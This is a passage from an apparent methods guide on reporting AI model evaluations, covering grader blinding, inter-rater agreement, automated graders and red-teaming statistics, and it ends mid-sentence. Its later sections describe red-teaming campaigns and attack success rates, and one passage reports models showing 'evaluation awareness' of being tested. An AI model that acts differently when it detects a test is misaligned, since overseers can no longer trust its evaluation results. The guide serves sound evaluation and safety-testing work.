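The people who analyse the grades can be blinded too. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) hid the models' identities throughout the analysis, which makes it harder to choose a method because it favours one model.

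Graders who see only answers from the developer's own model will probably guess where the answers came from. To blind them, the developer needs to mix in answers from other sources, such as physicians or a competitor's model.

### The procedure

1. Remove identifying marks. Jiang, Sun and Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information*, removed model names, interface labels, logos and timestamps from the answers of five models. Developers should also look for sentences in which a model names itself.
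2. Give each answer a random code. If every code for one model starts with "A", graders can link its answers and form an opinion of the model.
3. Randomise the order, preferably separately for each grader. Otherwise one model's answers could all reach the graders when they are tired. In side-by-side comparisons, randomise which answer appears first.
4. Keep graders apart until they have all submitted their grades.
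5. Give the key, which matches codes to sources, to someone who does not grade. In *Open-source versus proprietary large language models for academic writing in medicine*, a co-author who did no rating held the key and released it only after all the ratings were complete. The report should state who held the key and when they released it.

### How much unblinded assessors exaggerate

Medical researchers have measured what happens without these precautions. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) examined 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which both blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. Comparing assessors within the same trial is more reliable than comparing blinded trials with unblinded ones, because the blinded trials may be better run in other ways.

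On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratios were 36% more favourable to the new treatment (a ratio of 0.64, with a 95% interval of 0.43 to 0.96). If blinded assessors found that a treatment halved the odds of failure, an odds ratio of 0.50, unblinded assessors would typically have found 0.32. The unblinded assessors were more lenient with both groups, recording 35% fewer failures than the blinded assessors among patients who received the new treatment and 18% fewer among the others.

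In the median trial, reclassifying only 3% of patients would have removed the bias. Blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of assessments in the trials with data on agreement, so fairly good agreement doesn't rule out bias.

If the physicians wrongly passed 24 of the health model's 800 answers, its measured accuracy would rise by 3 percentage points, which is more than the margin of error. Measured rates of rare harms are even more sensitive to such errors. If 16 answers were unsafe and the physicians rated 8 of them safe, the measured unsafe rate would fall from 2% to 1%.

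The 36% figure is uncertain, and results varied enormously between trials. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled three studies of this kind, covering 83 trials, and found a smaller exaggeration of about 14% (ratio 0.86, interval 0.81 to 0.92). Comparisons between different trials are less consistent. Pitre and colleagues pooled twelve such studies and found a ratio of 0.82, but the only one with an adjusted estimate found no clear effect (1.04). *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* also reports a negligible effect in studies that combined objective and subjective outcomes.

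The within-trial results are more convincing because blinded and unblinded assessors judged largely the same patients. They suggest that the bias is probably modest on average but can be large in a particular study. Most of the outcomes in the trials that Hróbjartsson and colleagues reviewed were subjective, as are many judgements about free-text answers. Checking a date against an answer key leaves much less room for bias.

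### The same text with different labels

In medicine, unblinded assessors usually favour the new treatment. Experiments with labelled text suggest that graders who know an answer came from AI may instead grade it more harshly.

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, asked 556 people which of two passages better matched a given literary style. One passage was by the French writer Raymond Queneau, in translation, and the other was by GPT-4. Without labels, people chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time. This fell to 47.8% with correct labels and rose to 61.5% with the labels swapped. A developer could have reported a small win for the model or no clear preference, depending on whether it blinded the readers. Queneau's name was on the human label, so his reputation may explain part of the effect.

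Thirteen AI models did the same task and were swayed even more by the labels. They chose GPT-4's passage 29.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 64.1% when they were swapped. Developers should therefore hide labels from automated graders too, although *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) found that some of these graders also favour their own model family.

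*Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) found a similar preference in rephrased text, news summaries and persuasive writing. Raters could not tell human and AI text apart without labels, but they favoured text labelled "Human Generated" by a preference score of over 30%, even when the labels were wrong.

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed identical medical advice to 2,280 people across two experiments. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when its label mentioned AI, even if the label also mentioned a physician. The effects were small, at a little over a quarter of a standard deviation in the first experiment, and the label did not change how easy people found the advice to understand.

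Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, varied both the real author and the stated one. Chatbot answers averaged 3.30 out of 5 for empathy when people thought a chatbot had written them, and 3.65 when they thought a physician had. Physicians' answers averaged 2.33 and 2.58 respectively. The stated author affected ratings, but less than the real author did. In the final sample, 978 people had been told "physician" and 476 "chatbot". Ruben and colleagues had excluded about 1,000 people, including those who misidentified the stated author, and if this caused the imbalance, the groups may no longer be fully comparable.

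These participants were mostly members of the public judging style, empathy or trustworthiness, so the results may not apply to physicians marking answers against a key. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* compared blinded and unblinded assessments by physicians, who judged 99% of citations relevant when unblinded and 86% when blinded. But the two sets of answers differed, and most of the gap came from one model's poor citations in the blinded set, so the study can't isolate the effect of blinding.

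### How graders recognise the source

Graders may recognise a model by its style even when its name is removed. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their graders might have done so from wording, formatting or lists. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice about medicines, all three evaluators could reliably pick out ChatGPT's answers, which the paper calls "de facto unblinding". The paper suggests that the evaluators may have known from earlier research that chatbots tend to write longer answers. They were also co-authors, so they had more reason than most graders to think about the source of each answer.

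People also guess from a text's style whether AI wrote it. Participants in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) suspected AI when comments were polished, generic or consistently structured, and suspected a human author when they saw typos or emotional language. Some did so even when the comments were labeled otherwise.

*Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models in English and Chinese. The researchers randomised the order of the answers and hid the models' names until the two reviewers had agreed on their scores. But the reviewers could see which language they were reading, so the comparison between languages was unblinded. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some models have recognisable styles, but argue that reviewers would have struggled to identify them among 6,600 answers. The volume could equally have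 helped reviewers recognise the models, since it gave them about 600 examples of each model's writing.

Developers can make sources harder to recognise by putting all the texts in the same template. Zanardo, Albano and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Can AI write reports like a radiologist?*, with uneven results. ChatGPT followed the format that a hospital's radiologists used for spinal scan reports, but one of the five readers still identified the source of 94.4% of the reports. Heavier editing would mean that graders no longer judge what users will see, so developers should disclose any edits beyond removing names and logos.

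### Asking graders to guess

The simplest test of blinding is to ask graders where they think each answer came from. Developers should ask only after locking the grades, as Jiang and colleagues did, because the question encourages graders to look for clues. Developers could use the format from *Confidence without consensus?*, a study of urology abstracts in which reviewers chose "Human", "AI" or "Unsure", rated their confidence and could explain their choice. An explanation such as "too many bullet points" would suggest that formatting revealed the source.

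For each of 20 answers, Jiang and colleagues' two graders guessed which of five models had written it. They were right 11 times out of 40 (27.5%), compared with 20% expected by chance. The difference was not statistically significant, but the 95% interval ran from 14.6% to 43.9%, so the graders could have been guessing at random or identifying the models at twice the chance rate. Forty guesses were too few to show that blinding had worked.

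Overall accuracy can also mislead when most of the reports come from one source. Zanardo and colleagues' readers saw 104 reports by radiologists and 21 by ChatGPT, so a reader who called every report human would have been right 83.2% of the time. An orthopaedic surgeon was right only 78.4% of the time but caught 19 of the 21 AI reports, and mistook 25 of the radiologists' reports for AI. A trainee radiologist also mistook 25 but caught only 3 AI reports. Developers should report these counts for each grader, because an average could hide that blinding worked for the trainee and failed for the surgeon.

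Suppose the health model's developer mixed physicians' answers with the model's. After grading, each of the twelve graders guessed the source of 20 answers, half of them from the model.

| True source | Guessed "model" | Guessed "physician" | "Not sure" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health model | 60 | 30 | 30 | 120 |
| Physician | 36 | 54 | 30 | 120 |

The graders guessed correctly in 114 of the 180 cases in which they made a guess. That is 63%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 70% if the guesses were independent, so blinding had partly failed. They made no guess in another 60 cases. A careless developer could divide by all 240 cases, get 47.5%, and present the graders as no better than a coin toss. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) prevents this confusion by reporting each rater's accuracy both with and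 without the cases in which the rater made no guess.

The same study also splits quality scores by the source each rater guessed. Suppose the health model's graders had marked as correct 52 of the 60 answers they attributed to a model (87%) and 28 of the 30 they attributed to a physician (93%). The gap could reflect a bias against AI, but with so few answers it could easily be chance. Graders may also have guessed "model" because an answer was wrong.

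Even a clear failure of blinding doesn't prove that the grades are biased, and a grader who can't identify the source may still strongly prefer one source's work. The trainee who identified only 3 of ChatGPT's 21 reports gave the conclusions of all 21 a median score of 2 out of 5, compared with 5 for the radiologists' reports. Recognising the source can hardly explain that gap.

### Saying who was blind to what

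*Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* reviewed 52 trials. All 18 that relied on assessors' ratings reported blinding the assessors, but five of them did not explain how they maintained the blinding. AI developers could easily leave out the same information, since STREAM's blinding item covers only whether grading was blind.

Gökmen, Maden and Zengin (2026), in *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes*, state more specifically that their two surgeons did not know which type of prompt had produced an answer or whether the researchers had classed the case as urgent. This detail lets readers judge how much the blinding could achieve. The surgeons could read the case descriptions, so they could presumably recognise many of the urgent cases anyway.

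The health model's developer could write:

> "We did not tell the graders who had commissioned the work, who or what had written each answer, what result we hoped for, or what grades others had given. Three graders had worked for us before and may have guessed that we were the client. We mixed the model's 800 answers with 200 by physicians who were not graders, and our accuracy figures exclude the physicians' answers. We removed names, logos and statements such as 'as an AI', but did not change length or formatting. Each answer had a random code, and each grader saw the answers in a different random order. An employee who did not grade answers or analyse results kept the key to the codes until we had locked all the grades. The graders then guessed the source of 240 answers. They were unsure about 60 and right about 114 of the other 180 (63%), so blinding partly failed. We publish each grader's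 guesses and the grades split by guessed source."

### When graders need to know

Some tasks require graders to see material that may identify the developer. For example, to judge whether an AI agent deleted a file without permission, a grader has to read the record of its tool use, which may have recognizable tool names or a recognizable layout. The developer can replace distinctive names with neutral ones, but should not remove steps that the grader needs to assess. It can also have a separate, blinded group grade the finished work.

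Citations cause similar difficulties because AI systems cite different sources and present them differently. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* therefore treated its comparison of answers with citations as secondary.

Blinding can also defeat the purpose of a test. If a developer claims that patients will follow its model's advice, participants should know that the advice comes from AI, as real patients would. Participants in Reis and colleagues' second experiment were less willing to follow identical advice when they believed AI was involved, an effect that a blinded test would not have detected.

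A developer that does not blind graders to something should state what the graders knew and why they needed to know it. Three of the 52 psychological trials reported unblinded assessors. The reason given in one was that the trial was open-label, meaning that patients knew their treatment, but this alone doesn't prevent researchers from blinding the assessors. Similarly, a grader who must know which model produced an answer can still work without seeing other graders' scores or knowing what result the developer wants.

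## Measuring agreement between graders and with automated graders

The health model's developer has now supported its accuracy claim, but not its claim that the model is "rarely unsafe". To test the safety claim, it hired two more physicians, who independently rated all 1,000 responses as safe or unsafe. They rated the 200 refusals too, because a refusal can leave someone without urgent advice.

| | Second physician: unsafe | Second physician: safe | Total |
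|---|---|---|---|
| First physician: unsafe | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| First physician: safe | 15 | 960 | 975 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The two physicians gave the same rating to 965 of the 1,000 responses, so the developer could truthfully report "96.5% agreement between physicians". Yet of the 40 responses that at least one physician flagged as unsafe, both flagged only five.

### Correcting for chance

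Percent agreement is the share of cases that two graders labelled the same way. It is easy to understand, but it is nearly always high when one label is rare. A physician who marked every response safe without reading any would agree with the second physician 98% of the time, more often than the first physician did.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with pₑ, the agreement two graders would reach by chance if each kept their own overall rate of flagging:

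κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

The first physician flagged 2.5% of responses and the second flagged 2%. By chance, both would flag 0.025 × 0.02, or 0.05%, and neither would flag 0.975 × 0.98, or 95.55%, so the agreement expected by chance (pₑ) is 95.6%. Kappa is therefore (0.965 − 0.956) ÷ (1 − 0.956), or about 0.20, much closer to chance (0) than to perfect agreement (1). The 95% interval is wide, from about 0.04 to 0.37, even with 1,000 responses, because the physicians flagged so few.

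Agreement on the "unsafe" label alone is easier to explain. When one physician called a response unsafe, the other usually disagreed. The two physicians used that label 45 times in total, and 10 of those uses (22%) were on the five responses that both flagged. Agreement on the "safe" label was 98%.

Critics of kappa object that it tends to fall as a label gets rarer. If each physician had flagged half of the responses and they had still agreed on 96.5%, kappa would have been 0.93. Some statisticians prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.96 for the health model's ratings. A developer that picks its measure after seeing the grades can therefore make the same ratings look poor or excellent. For a safety claim, the kappa of 0.20 is more informative, because nearly all the agreement behind the 0.96 concerns responses that neither physician thought dangerous.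 If the developer publishes the four counts in the table, readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

### Which measure suits which data

| Measure | Suitable data | What to state with it |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Any categories, as a supplement to the other measures | How common each label was |
| Cohen's kappa | Categories, with the same two graders throughout | Whether it was weighted, and how |
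| Fleiss' kappa | Categories, with three or more graders per case | The number of graders per case |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories, ranks or numbers, with any number of graders and some grades missing | The type of data it assumed |
| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | Numerical scores, such as 1 to 5 | Whether it describes one grader or an average |

Fleiss' kappa estimates chance agreement from all the graders' pooled labels, so different people can grade different cases. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the health model's safety ratings, Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and alpha all round to 0.20, so the choice among them matters much less here than using one of them instead of percent agreement.

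Scores on a scale need a measure that accounts for the distance between them. Two graders who score an answer 4 and 5 disagree less than two who score it 1 and 5, but unweighted kappa treats both disagreements as equal. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for scores that are close. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers, rather than from graders' habits or random error.

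Developers should report agreement as a number, because words such as "good" and "moderate" are used inconsistently. Mei and colleagues call a kappa of 0.52 "fair" in their methods section and a kappa of 0.25 to 0.3 "moderate" in their template for good reporting. Developers should also state how many cases the figure covers. The median was 190 among the papers Mei and colleagues audited that reported agreement. At the health model's rate, a sample of 190 responses would contain about one that both physicians flagged.

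### One grader or the average of several

Averaging several graders' scores cancels out some of their individual errors, so the average is more reliable than any one score. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* had three clinicians rate each answer to questions about diabetes. The ICC for overall quality was 0.27 for one clinician's score and 0.53 for the average of three.

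A standard formula links the two figures. If one grader's reliability is r, the reliability of the average of k graders is kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r). With r at 0.272 and three graders, this gives 0.816 ÷ 1.544, or 0.53. If a developer has three physicians grade a small sample to measure agreement, then uses one physician per answer for the rest of the test, it should report the single-grader figure, because most of its grades come from a single physician.

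The formula also shows how many graders a study would need. To reach 0.75, the diabetes study would have needed about eight clinicians per answer for overall quality. For clinical accuracy, where a single clinician's reliability was only 0.087, it would have needed about 32.

The ICC also depends on how much the answers differ. The chatbot's answers averaged 4.37 out of 5 and the clinicians' averaged 3.58, which gave graders a difference they could agree on. Single-grader reliability fell to 0.154 within the chatbot's answers alone and to 0.045 within the clinicians', so graders barely agreed on which answers within a set were best. This is less of a problem for the study's main result, because individual errors largely average out over 864 ratings, but it would be a serious problem for a developer that wanted to pick out its model's worst answers.

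Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, reached much higher agreement. Five clinicians rated 252 chatbot answers about diabetic kidney disease. For accuracy, the ICC was 0.647 for one clinician and 0.902 for the average of five, and Fleiss' kappa for safety was 0.854. Before grading, the researchers listed the essential content and important errors for each question. The clinicians had 90 minutes of training and practised on 30 answers from outside the test. This preparation probably helped, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to prove it.

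### Turning two grades into one

Adjudication is the rule by which differing grades become one final grade. For the health model, the rule changes the unsafe rate eightfold.

| Rule | Unsafe responses | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both physicians must flag the response | 5 | 0.5% |
| A third physician settles the 35 disputes, and flags 14 | 19 | 1.9% |
| One flag is enough | 40 | 4% |

Sampling error is small compared with the effect of the adjudication rule. The 95% interval is about 0.2% to 1.2% under the strictest rule and 3.0% to 5.4% when one flag is enough. A developer that discloses its sample size and margin of error but not its adjudication rule therefore leaves out the biggest source of uncertainty.

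No rule for combining grades is right for every test. Counting an answer as unsafe if any grader flags it is cautious, but the unsafe rate rises with each extra grader, and one anxious physician can raise it a lot. Yu and colleagues used a majority of five graders and classed 30 of the 252 answers (11.9%) as unsafe. A majority is less sensitive to one unusual grader, but it can overrule the only specialist who noticed the danger. Among the papers in Mei and colleagues' audit that described how they resolved disagreements, 38% used a majority vote, 24% averaged the grades and 17% had a process for reaching consensus.

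Discussion may improve the final grades, but the agreement figure has to come from the grades people gave beforehand, because graders who talk until they agree will always show 100% agreement. Yu and colleagues allowed discussion only in the practice round. They then locked each clinician's ratings before combining them, and calculated agreement from the independent ratings.

If a third physician reviews only the 35 disputed responses, nobody rechecks the 960 that the first two both called safe. The developer could mix 200 of those 960 in with the disputed responses without saying which are which. If the third physician flagged two of the 200 as unsafe, that would suggest roughly ten more unsafe responses among the 960, raising the rate from 1.9% to about 2.9%.

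Developers should also state whether they are counting flagged responses or individual flags. In the diabetes study, clinicians raised a major safety concern in 3 of their 432 ratings of chatbot answers (0.7%). Each of the 144 answers had three ratings, so the three concerns could all be about one answer or about three different answers (2.1%).

### Why agreement is not correctness

Two physicians who learned the same outdated guideline will agree and both be wrong. Training graders can have the same effect, because it teaches them to apply a shared rule whether or not the rule is good.

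Low agreement can also mean that graders missed many problems or that they raised many false alarms. Suppose every flag on the health model's responses was correct and the physicians missed unsafe responses independently of each other. The first physician caught 5 of the 20 unsafe responses that the second found, which suggests that the first catches about a quarter of all unsafe responses. The first physician's 25 flags would then be about a quarter of the true total, so about 100 responses, or 10%, would be unsafe. But if every response flagged by only one physician was a false alarm, the true rate could be 0.5%. The developer can't tell from the ratings alone which estimate is closer to the truth, so it needs other evidence, such as the physicians' results on calibration items with known answers.

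Graders can disagree without either of them making an error. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) recorded AI safety researchers discussing why they had scored research proposals differently. In 17% of disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Clearer text and more time might have prevented many of these. But 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views on how to weigh a proposal's importance, novelty and practicality. A language model sorted the disagreements into these categories, so the percentages are approximate.

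An agreement statistic can't separate these causes. As Mei and colleagues point out, low agreement may reflect real subjectivity or just unclear instructions. A developer can learn more by asking graders to regrade some answers a few weeks later. A physician who reverses many of their own grades is inconsistent, while two physicians who each repeat their grades but still differ probably hold different views. In that case the developer should report the split and the reasons for it, since a majority vote would hide both.

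### A safety disclosure for the health model

> "Two physicians, recruited, trained and blinded in the same way as our accuracy graders, independently rated all 1,000 responses. 'Unsafe' meant that following the response could cause serious harm or delay urgent care. Both physicians flagged the same 5 responses, only the first flagged another 20, and only the second flagged another 15. They agreed on 96.5% of responses, but agreement on the 'unsafe' label was 22% (Cohen's kappa 0.20, 95% interval 0.04 to 0.37). We measured agreement before any discussion and dropped no responses. The rule we filed before testing counts a response as unsafe if either physician flags it, so our unsafe rate is 4% (95% interval 3.0% to 5.4%). It would be 0.5% if both physicians had to flag a response. Of the 40 flagged responses, 34 were among the 800 answers and 6 were among the 200 refusals. Given these results,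 we have withdrawn the claim that the model is 'rarely unsafe'."

### Checking an automated grader

Two physicians can read 1,000 responses, but they can't read 100,000. Developers therefore often use automated graders. The developer should first check the automated grader against people:

1. Take a sample of cases from the test that the automated grader will score, with answers from the model under test.
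2. Have at least two people grade each case independently, without seeing the automated grade.
3. Keep these cases separate from the ones that the developer used to refine the grader's instructions.
4. Compare the automated grader with the people, and the people with each other, using the same measure.
5. Repeat the check whenever the grader, its instructions or the model under test changes.

Step 5 may become necessary even if the developer doesn't want to change anything. According to Ai2's *astabench update spring 2026* (2026), providers deprecated the models that scored two parts of its benchmark of scientific work, so Ai2 switched to newer models from the same families.

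Percent agreement is as misleading for automated graders as it is for human graders. Suppose the health model has 100,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are unsafe, and an automated grader flags 80% of the unsafe ones and 2% of the safe ones. It flags 800 unsafe conversations and 1,980 safe ones. It classifies 97.8% of all conversations correctly, but 71% of its flags are false alarms, and it flags 2.78% of conversations as unsafe, nearly three times the true rate of 1%.

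A developer that knows the grader's error rates can correct for them. The estimated true rate is the flagged rate minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. Here that is (2.78% − 2%) ÷ (80% − 2%) = 1%. But the correction is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. With the same number of flags, the estimate would be 1.6% if that rate were 1.5%, and 0.4% if it were 2.5%. To measure a false-alarm rate of 2% to within half a percentage point, people would have to grade about 3,000 safe conversations.

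The human grades also have to be reliable enough to check an automated grader against. If they came from the health model's two physicians, an automated grader could match each physician on only 22% of "unsafe" labels, and the developer could still claim that the grader agreed with physicians as well as they agreed with each other.

For a safety claim, a model report should go further than the three criteria that McCaslin and colleagues set for automated graders, and include:

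- the grader's exact version, its full instructions and the dates of use;
- how the developer chose the human-graded sample, and how many cases it contained;
- who the human graders were, and how well they agreed with each other;
- how many cases the people and the automated grader labelled the same way, and how many they labelled differently in each direction;
- the cut-off, if the grader gives a score that the developer turns into a yes or a no.

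The choice of cut-off can change what a reported percentage means. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic reported that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's automated audit transcripts had an "evaluation awareness" score of 6 or higher. An automated judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. Scores of 2 to 5 covered weak evidence, but also cases where the model's internal signals showed awareness of a test without any link to its actions. The 43% therefore doesn't count every transcript in which the model showed signs of recognising a test. Publishing the share of transcripts at each score would make this clearer.

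### HealthBench's grader and the physicians

OpenAI's comparison of HealthBench's automated grader with physicians is one of the larger public checks. Physicians and GPT-4.1 both judged whether model responses met the 34 shared criteria. GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 score of 0.709, while blind guessing scores about 0.5 at best. For a yes-or-no question, macro F1 averages the agreement on each label, calculated as for the "unsafe" label above. The health model's two physicians would score (0.22 + 0.98) ÷ 2, or 0.60.

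OpenAI also measured how well individual physicians agreed with their colleagues' grades, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them better than the average physician did in five of HealthBench's seven themes. *MeditronFO* later found a similar result. This is good evidence that GPT-4.1 can replace a typical physician on these criteria without making the grades less consistent. It is weaker evidence that the grades are right, because the physicians often disagreed with each other, so matching them as well as a colleague does is not very demanding.

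The result also covers only the shared criteria and only GPT-4.1 as the grader. Most of HealthBench's criteria are each specific to a single conversation, and *MeditronFO* showed that a grader's leniency can differ between the two kinds. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 to grade its own HealthBench run, so it can't rely on the 0.709 and needs a separate comparison.

### Known biases

*DesignTaste* (2026), a benchmark of visual design, cites a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues that examined three biases in automated graders. The graders can favour an answer because of its position, because it is longer, or because they generated it.

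Position bias is the easiest to deal with, because the developer can show the grader each pair of answers in both orders. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) did this for 1,200 pairs of research proposals by four models, which produced 2,400 judgments. It also checked that the order had been reversed each time and hid the models' names. A developer should also report how often the verdict changed with the order. Averaging the two results stops either answer from benefiting from its position, but a grader whose verdicts often change with the order may not be judging the content well.

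To test an automated grader for length bias, a developer can pad some answers with harmless repetition and see whether their scores rise. If they do, the grader may be rewarding a wordy model for the length of its answers.

A grader model's preference for its own work is harder to remove, because the model may recognise its own style even when the answer doesn't name it. The study of German clinical questions found that some graders also favour their whole model family. A developer that grades its model with another of its own models should therefore have a competitor's model regrade a sample. If the two graders rank the tested models differently, human graders should review the answers that the two graded differently.

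Automated graders can be inconsistent as well as biased, as Hisada and colleagues found when theirs graded the same answers again.

### TASTE

On HealthBench, an automated grader applies written criteria. Baig and colleagues tested models on deciding which of two AI safety research proposals is better, a task that depends much more on judgement. There was no answer key, so they used experts' preferences as the standard.

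Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 on a scale of 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. A pair of proposals could enter the test only if one researcher's revised scores for the two differed by at least two points and that researcher reported strong confidence in both. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. The final test, published in August 2026, had 92 pairs.

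The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The other models did no better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimated that humans match the labels 77% of the time, using scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who supplied the label.

That 77% applies only to pairs on which an expert had a strong preference. Before discussion and without filtering, researchers agreed with their colleagues' preferences only 53% of the time. Discussion alone didn't help, and agreement afterwards was 49%. Agreement reached 68% only for judgments researchers made with strong confidence after discussion, and rose further when the scores were at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues chose these filters partly because they raised agreement in the same data, so 77% may be slightly too high, but they think their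 way of combining different researchers' scores makes it slightly too low.

The sample is also small. If the pairs were independent, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points for Fable 5 and about 9 points for the human experts. The true margins are probably larger, because the 92 pairs reuse the same 50 proposals. Fable 5 was probably worse than the experts, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

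A reader of the team's LessWrong post, *taste can ai models judge ai safety research proposals*, objected that neither the experts nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The experts had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15 proposals, or ten minutes per proposal. The objection is reasonable if the labels are treated as the truth about which research is worth doing, but it matters less if the aim is to predict experts' quick reactions.

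The models' mistakes resembled the known biases. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, and the models that shifted most tended to score worse, even though the final scores averaged both orders. Models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

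Newer models did no better. Baig and colleagues' comparison included models released after Fable 5, such as Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, and none of them scored clearly above chance. On 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the lowest score, about 41%, may be bad luck rather than a consistent preference for proposals that experts dislike. Developers therefore can't assume that a newer model will grade better.

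A low score on TASTE also doesn't prove that a model's research judgement is bad, because the experts could be wrong. Baig and colleagues cite other studies that measure research judgement by later results, such as how experiments turned out. Where such results exist, developers should check both automated graders and human experts against them.

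## Reporting red teaming, human baselines and uplift studies

Red teamers and participants in baseline and uplift studies provide evidence through their own performance, whereas the people discussed so far judged a model's answers. Their results depend on how long and how hard they worked, so a model report has to describe their effort as well as their qualifications.

### Why "no serious problem found" says little

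Suppose the health model has a dangerous weakness that a skilled tester would need 50 hours on average to find, with the same chance of finding it in every hour. Ten hours of red teaming would miss it about 82% of the time, and 200 hours about 2% of the time. In either case, if the testers missed it, the developer could truthfully write that red teamers "found no serious problem".

SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, reported more detail about its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Three of its experts, all with doctorates and with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spent a total of about 22 hours talking to two pre-release versions. SecureBio had access for a week in April 2026, with the filter for biological content switched off. It did not systematically test whether users could bypass the model's safeguards, so it was unsure whether the safeguards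 would stop a highly motivated user. Readers can see from these details that the testers were well qualified but their testing was fairly brief, averaging just over seven hours each.

A report should also define what counts as success. On one of SecureBio's automated tests, GPT-5.5 fully or partly refused 23% of the time, but even then it typically submitted a partly correct answer. A developer that counted every refusal as a safe result would miss those answers.

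STREAM's criterion on safeguards applies well to red teaming, though the standard's first version was not designed for it. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which safeguards were active for each version they tested, whether anyone tried to bypass them, and how rigorous those attempts were, for instance by reporting the hours spent. If nobody tried, the developer should explain why.

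The stopping rule also affects how many failures are reported. A team that stops at its first serious failure will report one, however many there are. A developer that fixes each failure and tests again until a round finds none can truthfully say that the final round found no failures. It should therefore report every round and the hours spent on each.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean result, meaning a test with no harmful responses, should change a reader's mind. If one model responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 and a safer model to one in 2,000, the first would produce a clean result on a 520-prompt test 59% of the time and the second 77%, so a clean result barely helps to tell them apart. If the rates were 1% and 0.5%, 458 clean prompts would be enough to multiply the odds in favour of the safer model by ten. Kaur therefore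 rejects the view that clean results are worthless, because they are good evidence about common harms even though they are poor evidence about rare ones.

Skilled testers can provide more evidence with fewer attempts. In Kaur's illustration, a red-teaming campaign succeeds against an unsafe model 90% of the time and against an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. One failed campaign is then as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts in the one-in-1,000 example. But if a campaign would succeed against either model 90% of the time, its result doesn't help distinguish them. Kaur invented these rates, and developers rarely know the real ones. A developer could estimate them roughly by including an older model with known weaknesses, without telling the testers, and reporting how many of the weaknesses they found.

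### Comparing attack success rates

Developers often summarise red teaming as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed in drawing out harmful behaviour. If the rate falls from one model to the next, they may present the new model as safer. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons are often unsound, because the two rates measure different things or measure them inaccurately.

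A red-teaming report has to state how many attempts testers made at each goal and how many had to succeed. Some studies have compared success rates based on different numbers of attempts. One reported a rate of 89% for one technique and 31% for another, but the first had 392 attempts at each harmful request and the second had only one. If a single attempt works 1% of the time, 392 attempts will produce at least one success about 98% of the time.

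Grading errors can also make two equally safe models look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of the attacks on each model succeed, and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. For the first model, the grader catches 76% of the successes and counts 16% of the failures as successes. For the second, these figures are 90% and 30%. The measured success rates are then 46% and 60%, so the second model looks less safe although it isn't. Developers should report both kinds of error separately for each model.

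The requests themselves may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts about political activities from one published test. Complying with only one of them would clearly break the provider's policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable, so a high "success" rate on this set is weak evidence about safety.

Their criticism applies to comparing rates, not to red teaming in general. A single harmful response still proves that the model can produce one, and it can show the developer what to fix.

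The health model's developer could write:

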